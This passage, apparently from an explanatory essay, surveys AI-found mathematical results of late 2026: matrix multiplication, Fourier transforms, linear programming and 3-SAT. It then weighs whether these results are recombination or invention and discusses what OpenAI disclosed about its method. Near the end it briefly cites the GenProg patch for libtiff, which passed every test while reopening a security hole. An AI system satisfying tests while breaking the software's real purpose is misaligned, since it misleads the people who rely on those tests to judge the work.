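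The earlier work clearly influenced the model in some cases. For a problem about charged particles, the published summary of the model's reasoning cites a related paper six times, but the finished manuscript never mentions it. Xie also reused a new part of one proof, a lemma about simple logic circuits with three layers of gates, to prove a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

### Other algorithms from the same months

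The table compares the best general methods known before October 2026 with OpenAI's results. It leaves out constant factors, which can be very large.

| Task | Earlier methods | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two n-by-n matrices | n^2.3712 steps | n^2.25 steps, the lowest possible exponent |
| Fourier transform of n values | n log n steps | n√(log n) steps, the fewest possible |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | n log n steps | slightly fewer than n log n steps |
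| Linear programming | steps increase with the number of digits in the data | steps depend only on the number of unknowns and limits |
| 3-SAT with n variables | exponential in n | less than exponential in n |

The Fourier transform separates a signal into its frequencies. OpenAI's October methods for this task and for multiplying numbers beat n log n very slightly. Even the related construction improved in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) takes about n(log n)^0.997 steps, less than 1 percent below n log n for a million values. In November, OpenAI found the exact rate of growth for the standard kind of circuit, n√(log n), as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). For a million values, √(log n) is about 4.5, while log n is about 20.

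David Harvey, who helped find the n log n method for multiplying numbers, wrote in an October note that people had widely believed it to be the best possible. Following that belief would have led the model away from the answer. Once the n log n method had been beaten, ordinary search became useful again. *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) cites an open GitHub project that works on the new bounds. The project includes a record found by hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements.

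A linear program is a problem of finding the best mix of activities under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of bread and cake that a bakery can make with its flour and oven time. Earlier algorithms could take more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits, even if the bakery had the same products and limits. Strongly polynomial algorithms avoid this, but researchers had found them only for special cases. *Strong polynomiality of the simplex method for totally unimodular linear programming problems* (2017) covers one such case. OpenAI's model found a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, described finding such an algorithm in November as one of the field's two big open problems.

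The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved on the same day, as Gil Kalai reported. The constraints of a linear program enclose a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture said that a fairly short path joins any two corners. Because the conjecture is false, even a perfect rule for choosing edges cannot keep the walk short from every starting corner.

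3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "x or y or not z". Researchers had long assumed that every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case, and many papers relied on that assumption. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* describes OpenAI's algorithm from October 26, which can also count the solutions.

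### Recombination or new constructions?

These results can be read as deep recombinations of known parts, found by extensive search with a reliable check. Sceptics had described earlier results the same way. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports the view that AI succeeds on problems that someone could solve by reading the entire literature and combining what is there. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind described the supposed limit as "LLMs can't jump". In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) argued that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Both essays date from August, when OpenAI had released ten results, and neither covers the autumn results.

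The matrix proof gives this reading some support, because shifting a polynomial, subtracting another, cancelling terms and adding a very small quantity are all standard moves. Amanov and colleagues' version also looks like a DreamCoder program library, with a short list of parts and explicit rules for joining them.

On the other reading, the proofs contain constructions that no list of stored parts would suggest. Specialists had worked on the matrix exponent for decades without using the gap in this way. The Unique Games Conjecture is a famous claim about how hard it is to approximate the solutions to some problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on it, said that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. Xie's survey also rates the proof's main device as new.

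But Xie calls a device new if he finds no precedent for it, "even though its parts are classical". The two readings may therefore describe the same proof at different levels of detail. The same difficulty arose with the line that looked entirely old in six-token fragments and entirely new in seven-token ones. Any algorithm is a recombination if the parts are small enough, since S and K can build every program.

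To tell the readings apart, one could first list the techniques in print by September 2026 and the rules for combining them, then count how many combinations a search must try before it finds the packing step. If the number is manageable, stored parts and search would explain the result. If it is astronomical, the model must have had a very good way of choosing combinations, and the list of parts would explain little. A proof like Amanov and colleagues' would be stronger evidence. If it showed that the older techniques and rules could never reach 9/4, the model must have added something to the list.

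Famous human inventions would not clearly do better on this test. Strassen's method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices using seven multiplications. Each multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination from the second, and every entry in a combination is added, subtracted or left out. That allows 81 combinations for each matrix, 6,561 possible products and about 5 × 10^26 ways to pick seven of them in order. Checking them all at a million a second would take more than 10^13 years, yet Strassen's method is one of them and uses only familiar operations. If this makes it mere recombination, then calling an algorithm "mere recombination" does not distinguish machine inventions from human ones.

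Chollet's own example of real invention is an antenna that a genetic algorithm designed, also by varying designs and keeping the best. By this standard, the matrix method is an invention too, and his statement to Carroll that language models cannot invent anything is not true of the models of late 2026.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its method

OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 percent of the problems. For the ten results from August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that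 finding all the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens.

These figures don't show how many approaches the model tried and abandoned within the three hours. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not publish its prompts, although thezvi quotes one line, which tells the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that a panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts.

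People chose the problems, and OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to release, but the problems did not contain the answers. For example, nothing in the question "How fast can a computer multiply matrices?" suggests polynomials or 9/4.

"Search with a reliable check" also describes these results less well than it describes AlphaEvolve, whose scorer runs every candidate program. Nobody can measure an exponent by running an algorithm, especially one that is faster only for impossibly large matrices. In August, the model wrote its proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, only after it had found the arguments and people had helped turn them into manuscripts. If the October procedure was similar, the model had to catch most of its mistakes through its own reasoning while it searched. According to thezvi, the summaries suggest that it spent much of its effort doing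 so.

People also have to work out which steps of a correct proof matter most. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that the November paper on matrices contains a second major result that OpenAI never announced. This result shows that a circuit of ordinary logic gates that checks a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. Two outside specialists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed the result while reading the paper, and Zamir thinks it may be more important than the one about matrices.

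### From exact problems to ordinary software

In all these cases, the specification is exact. A matrix method must give the right product for every pair of matrices, and fewer steps are better. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* calls coding the leading example of work with checkable answers. That is true of a sorting routine, but less true of a change to a large program whose tests cover only part of what its users need. For example, the GenProg patch for libtiff met its written specification by passing every test, but it reopened a security hole.

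The benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 tests work closer to ordinary programming. The coding company Cognition introduced it in October 2026 to grade AI-written code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest score in the company's comparison. That is high for such a strict standard, but the model still missed about half the marks in the same month that AI proved the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication.

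The two results come from different models, and the gap has more than one possible cause. A maintainer may reject a working change because it is hard to read, repeats a routine the project already has, or breaks an unwritten convention. In such cases, the model could have produced an acceptable program if it had been told what the maintainer wanted. A larger store of public code would help with common conventions but not with a maintainer's unstated preferences, which the model would have to ask about or infer from the project's history.
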